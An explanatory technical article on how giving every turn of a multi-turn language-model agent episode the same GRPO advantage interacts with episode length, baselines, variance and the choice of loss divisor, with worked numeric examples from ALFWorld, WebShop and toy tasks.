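# How giving every turn the same episode-level advantage biases agent training by episode length

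## How an agent's episode becomes training data with one advantage

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly writing a response and reading the result that a tool or simulated environment returns. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model's parameters makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely.

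Attempts at the same task can differ greatly in length, and common training methods give every step of an attempt the same score. Length bias arises when the update favours longer or shorter attempts for reasons unrelated to how well they turned out. Depending on how the training code counts outcomes and averages its loss, the agent may learn to take extra steps, stop early or use its tools less.

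### Turns, episodes and late rewards

A turn is one response from the model, after which the tool or environment usually returns some text, called the observation. An episode, which many papers call a trajectory or a rollout, is one complete attempt at a task and consists of one or more turns. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes an example episode with two turns, in which the model is asked which serial killer was nicknamed "Killer Clown". In the first turn, the model reasons briefly and writes a query for a Wikipedia search tool, which returns a passage about John Wayne Gacy. In the second, the model reasons about the passage and answers with his name.

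ALFWorld and WebShop are two environments that let an agent explore more freely. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text simulation of household tasks, such as heating a potato and putting it on the countertop, in which an agent moves about and handles objects by issuing short commands. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, in which an agent searches, clicks and then buys a product to satisfy one of 12,087 written requests.

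An ALFWorld episode opens with a description of the room and an instruction. In one example from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the instruction is to put a pillow in an armchair. The agent answers with a single command (go to, take, open and so on), and the environment describes the result. The agent first has to find the object, often by opening drawers and cabinets one after another, so the number of turns depends partly on luck. If a command fails, the environment replies only "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat the same mistake after a failed command. This is one way a failing episode can become very long.

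The reward often comes only at the end of an episode because nothing earlier shows whether the attempt worked. In WebShop, the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 when it clicks the buy button, which also ends the episode. Its earlier searches and clicks earn nothing. The reward is the fraction of the requirements that the purchase meets, scaled down if the product is the wrong type. One request from Yao and colleagues is for a black-and-blue sneaker that is good in the rain, has puffy soles and costs less than 90 dollars. The request specifies two attributes, one option (the colour) and a price limit, so an agent that buys an otherwise suitable sneaker in the wrong colour meets three of the four requirements and gets 0.75.

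The wait for feedback can be much longer. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent in Minecraft, where making a diamond sword requires gathering wood, building a crafting table, mining stone, smelting iron and finding diamonds. The agent typically gets no feedback on its progress until it has made the sword.

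### From a score to a change in probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by sampling from those probabilities. Policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement-learning algorithms in general use for language models, adjust the probabilities of what the model happened to sample. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the basic form of the update:

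$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \psi \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. For a language model, the action can be a single token and the situation all the text before it. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. The update makes the action more probable if the score $\psi$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, and a score further from zero produces a larger change. The update doesn't specify what a better action would have been. When the probability of a sampled token falls, the other tokens together gain that probability, whether or not any of them is better.

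Raw rewards make poor scores because, if success is worth 1 and failure 0, failed attempts contribute nothing and every success is reinforced equally, whether the task is easy or hard. Most methods therefore subtract a reference level, called the baseline, from the reward. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an outcome is than the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older but still common algorithm, gets its baseline from a second model, the value function, which learns to predict future reward from the text so far. The value function is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation needed.

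*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. These attempts form a group. With $G$ attempts and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

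where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a group has eight episodes, of which three succeed with reward 1 and five fail with reward 0. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The variance is 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.234, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.484. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failure has −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. Three times 1.29 equals five times 0.77, up to rounding, so the advantages add up to zero as long as each episode counts once.

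Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight when they compute the variance. The advantages are then +1.21 and −0.72, and the ratio between them is unchanged. The success rate affects the advantages much more. With one success in eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all eight episodes succeed or all eight fail, every numerator is zero and the group has no effect on the update. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO whose formula appears in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), uses only groups that contain at least one success and one failure.

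### Copying the advantage to every turn

The formula gives one number per episode, but the update needs a score for every sampled token. *DeepSeekMath* trained on mathematics problems, each with a single written answer, and gave every token in an answer that answer's advantage. Agent training extends this to episodes with many turns. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the resulting method as attaching the same scalar advantage to every turn of an episode, in contrast to methods that estimate a separate advantage for each turn. This copying is often called broadcasting, and the copied number is called a shared advantage.

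Only tokens the model generated receive the advantage, so observations, the text returned by tools, are excluded. If the "Killer Clown" episode is one of three successes in a group of eight, every token in the model's two pieces of reasoning, its search query and its answer receives an advantage of +1.29. The passage about Gacy receives none because the search tool produced it, and raising its probability would teach the model to write search results. Training code excludes such tokens with a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens the model generated.

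Copying the episode's advantage to every turn is crude because it doesn't separate helpful turns from harmful ones. In a failed ALFWorld episode, the turn in which the agent finds the potato gets the same −0.77 as the turn in which it puts the potato in the wrong place. However, copying doesn't necessarily bias the update by itself.

Before adding up the tokens' contributions, the code limits each one by clipping, a method GRPO takes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Training often makes several updates from one batch of episodes, so the model gradually departs from the version that generated them. For each token, the code computes the ratio $\rho$ of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and uses the smaller of $\rho A_i$ and $\operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i$ as the token's contribution. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$,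 the contribution of a token with a positive advantage stops increasing once the token is 20% more probable than at sampling, and that of a token with a negative advantage stops increasing once the token is 20% less probable. At the first update after sampling, the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

### One long sequence or one row per turn

Developers use two formats to pass an episode to the training code. The simpler one joins everything into a single sequence: the task, the first response, the first observation, the second response and so on, with a mask over everything the model did not write. *RL Algorithms for Agents*, from the open-source training library rLLM, calls agents that work this way cumulative and lists Search-R1, RAGEN and DeepSWE among the projects that use the format. This format preserves the full history, but the sequence grows with every turn, and a long episode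 can exceed the amount of text the model can read at once.

In the other format, stepwise training, each turn becomes a separate training example, or row. A row contains a prompt, with the task and a managed history, and the model's response. The history is usually the last few turns or a summary. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) used this format on ALFWorld, with a history setting of two, prompts of at most 2,048 tokens and responses of at most 512. Rows stay short however many turns an episode takes, but longer episodes produce more of them. A ten-turn episode produces ten rows and a forty-turn episode produces forty, and every row from an episode carries a copy of the same outcome. Each update in the paper's experiments used 16 tasks with eight episodes each. Those 128 episodes, at up to 50 turns each, could produce up to 6,400 rows.

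The rLLM library's newer trainer implements "Stepwise GRPO with Advantage Broadcasting" as follows.

1. Collect the episodes that belong to the same task into a group, and read one reward from each.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of those rewards, with one entry per episode.
3. Subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation, plus a millionth to avoid division by zero.
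4. Go through the turns of each episode and write that episode's advantage onto every one of them.

For the group with three successes in eight, step 3 yields +1.29 and −0.77. A ten-turn success then has +1.29 written on it ten times. The documentation of rLLM describes the sharing as an intentional design decision, and advises developers who want different advantages for different phases of the work to split the phases into separate trajectories. (The library's vocabulary is a trap here. Its "step" is a turn and its "trajectory" is an episode in the sense above, while its "episode" can bundle the trajectories of several cooperating agents, such as a solver and a judge.)

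An older mode in rLLM compared all first turns in a group with one another, then all second turns, and so on. The developers are retiring this mode, and the newer trainer uses broadcasting instead if a user selects it. rLLM's default is GRPO with broadcasting, but a run launched through rLLM does not always follow the four steps above. When rLLM runs on top of Verl, another training framework, Verl's own code computes the advantage unless the user changes a setting. Two experiments described as using "GRPO" may therefore have used different code to compute the advantage.

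### Where length can enter

Training runs each episode until it ends or reaches a limit, then scores it. It then computes the group's mean and standard deviation, copies each episode's advantage to all of its turns, clips each token's contribution and combines the contributions into the loss. An episode's length can affect the outcome through the turn limit, the group statistics and the divisor in the final average.

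The turn limit is the number of turns after which the software ends an episode. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. An ALFWorld agent that cannot find the potato keeps looking until it reaches the limit, so failures there commonly last the full 50 turns, while successes end sooner. WebShop episodes can end in a bad purchase as quickly as in a good one, so successes and failures are closer in length, and successes are sometimes longer. Only a purchase earns a reward, so a WebShop agent that runs out of turns with the right product on its screen, but has not bought it, gets nothing.

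Episode length affects the group statistics if the code averages over all the rows in a group, because it then counts each episode's outcome once per turn. The result is the turn-weighted mean that *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compares with the ordinary mean. The rLLM procedure instead counts each episode once.

The divisor needs some notation. Let $T_i$ be the number of turns in episode $i$, $n_{ij}$ the number of tokens the model wrote in turn $j$, and $N_i$ the total number of tokens it wrote in the episode. For a single group, and without the optional penalties that many implementations add, the quantity that training maximizes has the form

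$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{j=1}^{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_{ij}} c_{ij}\, \min\!\big(\rho_{ijt} A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{ijt}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

and the loss is the same quantity with a minus sign. The coefficient $c_{ij}$ is the weight that each token of turn $j$ receives before its advantage comes in. *DeepSeekMath* divided the sum for each answer by the length of that answer, and then averaged over the group. With one answer per attempt, that rule has only one reading. An agent's episode contains several responses, and a developer who adapts the formula must decide whether "length" refers to the tokens of a turn, the tokens of the whole episode, the number of turns, or some combination.

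He et al. average over the tokens within each turn and then divide by the episode's number of turns (turn-count division, or 1/T). DAPO, as *Reasoning Curriculum* writes it, uses the token mean, which sums over all tokens in the group and divides by their total number. Zhang et al. describe both the token mean and the row mean, which averages within each row and then over all rows. They also describe AsyncWebRL, which replaces each episode's turn count with a constant divisor shared by all episodes. The table gives the coefficient for each choice.

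| Averaging choice | Coefficient $c_{ij}$ on each token |
|---|---|
| Mean over an episode's tokens, then over episodes | $1/(G\,N_i)$ |
| Turn-count division | $1/(G\,T_i\,n_{ij})$ |
| Constant divisor $C$ | $1/(G\,C\,n_{ij})$ |
| Token mean | $1/\sum_k N_k$ |
| Row mean | $1/(n_{ij}\sum_k T_k)$ |

Two of these choices may differ by a single line of code. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, says that how the code combines token losses into one number matters more than one would expect.

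### A 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure

Zhang and colleagues give an example of two ALFWorld episodes of very different lengths. The same checkpoint, or saved version of the model, attempted the same household task in both. One episode succeeded after 14 turns, in which the model wrote 1,663 tokens, and the other failed at the 50-turn limit after 6,446 tokens.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
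| Turns (and rows, in stepwise training) | 14 | 50 |
| Response tokens | 1,663 | 6,446 |
| Response tokens per turn | 119 | 129 |
| Outcomes | 1 | 1 |

If the two episodes belonged to a group with three successes in eight and each episode counted once, the code would assign an advantage of +1.29 to each of the success's 1,663 tokens and −0.77 to each of the failure's 6,446 tokens. The failure has 3.9 times as many tokens almost entirely because it has 3.6 times as many turns, since its responses are only slightly longer.

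## When a shared advantage gives an unbiased update

Copying one advantage to every turn and adding up the turns can give an unbiased update even when episodes differ in length. Training aims to raise expected reward, so an update is unbiased if its average over all the episodes the agent could have sampled equals the gradient of expected reward (the direction in which a small change of parameters raises expected reward fastest). Its variance measures how far individual updates scatter around that average. The long failure's larger share of the tokens in the ALFWorld example therefore does not by itself show a bias against long episodes.

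### The gradient when episodes vary in length

Let $s_h$ be the text in front of the model at turn $h$, $a_h$ its response, and $o_h$ the observation that comes back, including whether the episode has ended. An episode $\tau$ with $T$ turns has probability

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{h=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\, P(o_h \mid s_h, a_h)$$

where $P$ describes the environment and does not depend on the parameters $\theta$. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, a sum over every possible episode, short or long. To differentiate it, use $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, the environment's terms drop out, and what remains is

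$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{h=1}^{T} u_h\Big], \qquad u_h = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)$$

The number of terms in this sum is random and depends on the model's choices, but the formula needs no extra term for the effect of the parameters on length, because a change in how often long episodes occur is already part of the change in $p_\theta(\tau)$. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) proves the formula for episodes whose stopping time depends on the policy. The proof requires only that every episode ends eventually, which a turn limit guarantees.

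Now subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This changes the expected update by $-\mathbb{E}[b \sum_h u_h]$. Suppose the episode has reached turn $h$. Averaged over the responses the model might give there,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_h \mid s_h] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_h) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_h) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so raising all of them by the same push does nothing. Whether the episode reaches turn $h$ at all depends only on earlier turns, so the average is zero at every turn that takes place, and the whole baseline term vanishes. Hence

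$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b) \sum_{h=1}^{T} u_h\Big]$$

as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled actions. The argument in fact allows a different baseline at each turn, and that baseline may depend on anything that happened before the model chose $a_h$.

The cancellation can be seen in a toy agent that either searches or answers at each turn, with probability 1/2 each. The episode ends when the agent answers or after three turns. The reward is 1 for an answer that follows at least one search, and 0 otherwise. The only parameter is the log-odds of searching, so $u_h$ is +1/2 for a search and −1/2 for an answer. The last two columns give each kind of episode's contribution to the average update, in units of 1/128.

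| Episode | Probability | Reward | Sum of $u_h$ | $b = 0$ | $b = 3/8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | +12 |
| Search, answer | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search, search, answer | 1/8 | 1 | +1/2 | +8 | +5 |
| Three searches, cut off | 1/8 | 0 | +3/2 | 0 | −9 |
| Total | 1 | | | +8 | +8 |

Differentiating the expected reward directly also gives 8/128, so both baselines give the correct expected update. With the baseline at the success rate of 3/8, the long failure pushes strongly against searching because its advantage of −3/8 applies to three turns. The one-turn failures push toward searching. Each has a smaller effect, but they occur four times as often. Reducing the long failure's contribution because it has more turns would therefore bias the update.

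For a language model, the log-probability of a turn is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so summing over turns means summing over every token the model wrote, without dividing by length. Under this formula, each of the 6,446 tokens in the failed ALFWorld episode should receive the full advantage.

### Wrong credit for a turn

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive GRPO from the same formula and arrive at a less favourable verdict on agents. They compare the shared advantage with the true advantage of a single turn, which is the expected future reward after taking $a_h$ minus the expected future reward $v(s_h)$ before taking it. GRPO subtracts an estimate of $v(s_0)$, the expected reward at the start of the task, and it counts the rewards of the whole episode. On average, for a given situation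 and action, the difference between the two is

$$\text{error}_h = \sum_{k=1}^{h-1} r_k + v(s_h) - v(s_0)$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$. The first part is reward that the agent had already earned and that $a_h$ cannot have caused. The second is the change in the agent's prospects since the start. Mishra and colleagues call the sum a bias, say that it grows linearly with the turn number, and conclude that GRPO is inherently a single-turn method.

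The linear growth comes from the past rewards. If the only reward arrives at the end and lies between 0 and 1, the first part is zero at every turn and the second stays between −1 and 1 however long the episode runs. The error can still be large enough to give a turn credit of the wrong sign. Suppose an ALFWorld agent succeeds with probability 0.375 from the start of a task and 0.8 once it has found the potato. It then picks one of two commands at random, where one raises the chance of success to 0.9 and the other lowers it to 0.7, so their true advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. Before division by the standard deviation, the shared advantage averages 0.9 − 0.375 = +0.525 for the good command and 0.7 − 0.375 = +0.325 for the bad one, whose credit should be negative.

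This does not bias the update. Both commands receive a common push of 0.425, which is exactly $v(s_h) - v(s_0)$, and a common push has no effect on average because the two probabilities must add up to one. Subtracting it leaves +0.1 and −0.1. The same holds for the general formula, because past rewards and $v(s_h)$ are both determined before the agent chooses $a_h$ and so together act as an additional baseline. Mishra and colleagues prove the identity that makes such terms average to zero when they introduce baselines, but do not apply it to the multi-turn error. Ribera Borrell and colleagues show directly that, for past rewards, the gradient is the same whether each turn counts all of the episode's rewards or only those from that turn on. The experiments of Mishra and colleagues do not test this, since they trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with a single written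 answer each.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the shared advantage at turn $k$ into three parts:

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R - q(s_k, a_k)}_{\text{luck after the turn}} + \underbrace{q(s_k, a_k) - v(s_k)}_{\text{true advantage}} + \underbrace{v(s_k) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{position before the turn}}$$

Here $q(s_k, a_k)$ is the expected reward after the action. When luck and position outweigh the true advantage, the shared advantage can have the wrong sign for that turn, and Li and colleagues conclude that the update can be reversed. This is correct for one sampled turn. Over many episodes, though, the luck averages to zero for every action and the position drops out because it acts as a baseline, so only the true advantage remains in the expected update. Li and colleagues' method, which restarts several attempts from the same turn and compares them, beat methods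 with a shared advantage by 21.5%. It also changes how training handles truncated histories and outdated samples, so the gain doesn't show how much the wrong credit hurt performance.

What the wrong credit does cost is precision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, compare GRPO with PPO for dialogue agents and find that, without the division by the standard deviation and in large groups, the two have the same average update. GRPO's variance is higher by approximately

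$$\Delta = \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert u_h \rVert^2\, (v(s_h) - b_h)^2\big]$$

where $b_h$ is GRPO's baseline at turn $h$. With a single final reward, $b_h$ is close to $v(s_0)$, so the quantity inside the bracket is the error of Mishra and colleagues, now squared and counted as noise. PPO avoids this noise only to the extent that its value function is accurate. If the value function's own errors add more than $\Delta$, GRPO is the less noisy of the two.

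Wang and colleagues assume a fixed number of turns, which their version of GRPO requires. Their method gives each turn its own reward and subtracts the group's mean from the reward of every remaining turn. If the number of turns varied, the total subtracted would depend on the agent's later actions and would no longer be a valid baseline. A single advantage for the whole episode doesn't have this problem, because the code subtracts the mean only once.

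### Signal dilution

How much noise the copying adds depends on how many turns matter. *Drowning in Routine* calls a situation routine if the distribution of the final reward is the same whichever action the agent takes there, and critical otherwise. A coding agent choosing which file to patch is at a critical turn. Once it has decided to look at the test failures, its next turn is nearly routine, because its chance of fixing the bug hardly changes whether it runs the full test suite, runs only the failing test or reads a saved log. Decision density, written $d$ here, is the expected number of critical turns divided by the total number of turns.

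At a routine turn the shared advantage is unrelated to the action, so $A_i u_h$ averages to zero. *Drowning in Routine* proves this for any advantage that depends only on the rewards in the group, including GRPO's, which divides by the group's standard deviation. But in any one episode $A_i u_h$ is not zero. If the agent happened to read the log in an episode that succeeded, the update makes reading the log more probable, and only episodes in which it read the log and failed reverse this. A method that estimates each turn's advantage perfectly gives routine turns an advantage of exactly zero, so it doesn't make these changes in the first place.

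The paper then asks what happens as routine turns accumulate around a fixed set of critical ones. Its result rests on the following assumptions:

- Every episode has the same number of turns, $T$, and the only reward comes at the end.
- The critical part of the task stays the same as $T$ grows, with a signal and a variance that neither vanish nor blow up.
- The number of routine turns grows in proportion to $T$, and the agent keeps varying its actions on them.
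- The advantages do not shrink to zero in episodes with many routine turns.
- The turn-level method has a perfect value function.

The average update then stays the same size, because only critical turns contribute to it. The variance of the shared-advantage update grows in proportion to $T$, while that of the turn-level update stays constant. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average update divided by its standard deviation, and so

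$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{turn}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{shared}}} \propto \sqrt{T} \propto d^{-1/2}$$

With a shared advantage, an agent that takes four times as many turns to make the same few decisions gets half the signal-to-noise ratio and needs about four times as many episodes to compensate. Only the routine turns lower the ratio. If most turns in a long task are critical, a value function is unlikely to be worth the resources it requires, according to the paper.

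The ratio is an upper limit. An agent that nearly always takes the same action at its routine turns produces little noise there, since $u_h$ is close to zero for an action with probability near one. A real value function also makes errors, which add noise to the turn-level update. If these errors are random, with a noise level of $\sigma^2$ per turn, the ratio falls to the order of $1/\sqrt{d + \sigma^2}$, and once $\sigma^2$ exceeds $d$, a lower density no longer increases it.

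The experiments use Diluted Doors, an artificial task in which the agent chooses one of four doors at each of four critical points. The final reward is the fraction of correct doors, so random choices earn 0.25 on average. The task also includes 0 to 50 routine turns for each critical point, and each routine turn offers four equivalent paths. Episodes therefore last 4 to 204 turns, and the density of critical points ranges from 1 down to 1/51. The agent is a transformer with about 30,000 parameters, trained with one step per group and no clipping.

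At the start of training, where the exact value function is known, the turn-level update had 2.30 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the shared-advantage update at density 1, and 17.41 times at density 1/51. Across all densities, this factor scaled as density to a fitted power of −0.508, close to the predicted −0.5. The effect on learning was smaller. At density 1, both methods reached a mean reward of 0.9 after about 77 training steps. At density 1/51, the shared-advantage method took 225 steps to reach it and the turn-level method took 102.

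That comparison counts training steps but not the compute each step takes. The turn-level method estimated its values by playing out eight fresh attempts from every situation it visited, which at 204 turns means more than 1,600 extra attempts per episode. The paper tested no language-model agents, and nobody has measured decision density in them. Diluted Doors also doesn't test length bias, because all episodes at a given density have the same length. It isolates the variance and shows that a shared advantage can slow learning considerably even when its average update points in the right direction.

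### What breaks exactness

Ordinary GRPO code violates all four assumptions of the derivation: the baseline is independent of the episode's own actions, there is no division by the standard deviation, the samples come from the current model, and the turns are combined in a plain sum.

The group mean includes the episode's own reward, which depends on its actions, but in a group of $G$ episodes this only scales the advantage by a constant factor. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that GRPO's advantage, before division by the standard deviation, equals $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage measured against the mean of the other episodes. In the group with three successes in eight, a success beats the mean of the other seven by 1 − 2/7 = 0.714, and 7/8 of that is GRPO's 0.625. Every episode's advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the direction of the update does not change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a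 practical guide to this kind of training, calls the difference modest at reasonable group sizes.

Episode length affects the update if the code computes a separate mean for each turn number. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write and revise GPU programs, with a reward after every turn and a baseline averaged over the episodes still running at that turn. With $N_t$ such episodes, the shrinkage factor is $1 - 1/N_t$. If 16 episodes start and only two reach the third turn, the factor falls from 15/16 to 1/2, so late turns count for less merely because other episodes stopped. Leaving each episode out of its own mean removes the effect. In their experiments, the corrected version outperformed the GRPO version at each of the three turns, producing more programs that were correct and at least as fast as the reference. The GRPO version stopped improving after about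 200 steps. The shrinkage alone could explain a gap like that only if early stopping was common, and Liu and colleagues do not separate it from other causes.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the relative weight of tasks. With rewards of 0 or 1, *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the expected update for a task is still the ideal gradient times a positive number, which depends on the success rate $p$. The proof uses only the probability of each whole attempt, so it applies to episodes of any length. In large groups the factor approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Training then raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. A task that the agent solves 5% of the time gets 2.3 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. If harder tasks also take more turns, this changes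 how much long episodes count overall, but it doesn't favour long or short episodes within a task. With graded rewards, such as WebShop's, the expected update in small groups is only approximately a rescaled ideal gradient.

Outdated samples are harder to correct. If an older version of the model generated an episode, the exact correction multiplies the episode's contribution by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. If the new model makes each token just 0.1% more probable, the product is about 5 for the 1,663 tokens of the ALFWorld success and about 630 for the 6,446 tokens of the failure. Ratios this uneven are useless in practice, so PPO and GRPO treat each token separately and clip its ratio. Li and colleagues point out that this cannot reproduce the exact correction, and that the discrepancy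 grows with length. Long episodes are also more likely to be outdated. In asynchronous training, short episodes finish first, and training on them changes the model while the old version is still generating the long ones.

Training on stale samples may matter more than normalising by length and by the standard deviation. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that a leave-one-out method trained only on fresh samples earned a higher reward than GRPO, whereas removing both normalisations from GRPO brought no clear gain. The agent trained with the leave-one-out method also wrote longer sequences and opened more web pages. Growing episodes therefore don't prove that the update is biased, since longer episodes may earn more reward.

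The last departure is the divisor. Dividing every episode's sum by the same number changes only the step size, though that can matter if the number changes during training. Ribera Borrell and colleagues tested an update that averages over all visited situations, which amounts to dividing the gradient by the expected episode length. In a task where a car must climb a hill, episodes shrank from about 10,000 time steps to about 100 during training, so the effective step size grew about a hundredfold, and the agent learned markedly worse than with the correct formula. A divisor that differs between episodes can also change the direction of the average update. If the toy agent's code divides each episode's sum by that episode's own number of turns, the results average −1/6 instead of 0, so the baseline no longer drops out and the direction can depend on which baseline the code subtracts.

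## Dividing each episode by its number of turns

Turn-count division (1/T) gives every episode the same total weight in the loss, so each turn of a long episode counts for less than each turn of a short one. For the toy agent that searches or answers, the exact update pushes toward searching by 1/16 on average. With the success rate of 3/8 as the baseline, turn-count division raises this push to 1/12, because the three-turn failures, which push against searching, keep only a third of their weight, while the one-turn failures, which push toward it, keep all of theirs. With a baseline of zero, the same division lowers the push to 1/48.

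The toy agent still learns to search more, as it should. In other tasks, dividing by the number of turns can make training favor one of two equally good choices, or even the worse of two. Which choice it favors depends on how long the successful and failed episodes that follow each choice last.

### The push on an early choice

Suppose an agent gives the response $a$ early in an episode and then succeeds with probability $q$. Episodes that contain $a$ last $s$ turns if they succeed and $f$ turns if they fail. The reward is 1 or 0 and the group's mean is $b$, so the advantage is $1-b$ after a success and $-b$ after a failure. (Dividing by the standard deviation would multiply every push in the group by the same number, so the derivation leaves it out.) Turn-count division scales these advantages to $(1-b)/s$ and $-b/f$, and the expected push on $a$ is

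$$\text{push}(a) = \frac{q(1-b)}{s} - \frac{(1-q)\,b}{f}$$

If lengths vary, $1/s$ stands for the average of $1/T$ over the successes, which short episodes affect most. If half of the successes last 5 turns and half last 35, their mean length is 20, but $s$ is about 9.

A common push has no effect, so the pushes matter only in comparison with one another. Between two choices, the update shifts probability toward the one with the larger push, even if both pushes are negative. If two choices each succeed as often as the group does on average, so that $q = b$, neither deserves preference. The formula then reduces to

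$$\text{push}(a) = b(1-b)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{f}\right)$$

So dividing by the number of turns favours the choice whose successes are short and whose failures are long. The table shows three cases, all with $q = b = 0.5$.

| What differs | Choice | Success length | Failure length | Push with 1/T | Push with a constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of successes | A | 5 | 20 | +0.0375 | 0 |
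| | B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Length of failures | A | 10 | 5 | −0.025 | 0 |
| | B | 10 | 50 | +0.020 | 0 |
| Length of both | A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

When only the successes differ in length, choice A gets 0.25/5 − 0.25/20 = 0.0375 and B gets 0, so the agent learns to prefer the quicker route to success, which a developer might welcome. When only the failures differ, the agent learns to prefer B, whose failures last 50 turns, over A, whose failures last five. This preference is undesirable because the two choices succeed equally often and B wastes 45 more turns each time it fails. When one choice leads to short episodes and the other to long ones whatever the outcome, the extra credit for quick successes cancels the extra penalty for quick failures, so the agent learns to prefer neither.

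A constant divisor $C$ removes the preference in all three cases because both terms then have the same denominator. The push becomes $(q-b)/C$, which depends only on how often the choice succeeds.

The distortion can also outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose choice A succeeds 30% of the time and choice B 70%, and the agent picks each one half the time, so $b$ is still 0.5. If A's successes last five turns and all other episodes last 20, A gets 0.15/5 − 0.35/20 = +0.0125 and B gets 0.35/20 − 0.15/20 = +0.010. The update slightly favours A, even though A fails more than twice as often as B. With a constant divisor of 20, A would get −0.010 and B +0.010.

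Later in an episode, the effect of dividing by length also depends on the agent's current chance of success. Suppose that chance is 0.8 whatever the agent does next, and the group's mean is 0.5. A response that leads to a 5-turn episode gets an average advantage of 0.3/5 = +0.06, and one that leads to a 20-turn episode gets +0.015. If the chance is 0.2, the advantages are −0.06 and −0.015. So the agent learns to prefer shorter episodes when its chance of success is above the group's mean and longer ones when it is below. Dividing by a constant would give both responses the same average advantage in each case and create no preference for either length.

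Dividing by the number of turns also shifts weight between tasks. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, leaves out this division because it would weaken learning on harder tasks that need more turns.

### The token-level version

Researchers already knew a version of this effect for single written answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced it to GRPO's division of each answer's loss by its number of tokens. This gives each token less weight in a longer answer, so the model comes to favour shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones. For example, each token of a 2,000-token wrong answer receives a quarter of the penalty it would in a 500-token one. The paper's correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), replaces the answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, and also drops the division by the standard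 deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics problems with each method. At first, answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their growth and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. The experiment changed both normalisations at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the length divisor.

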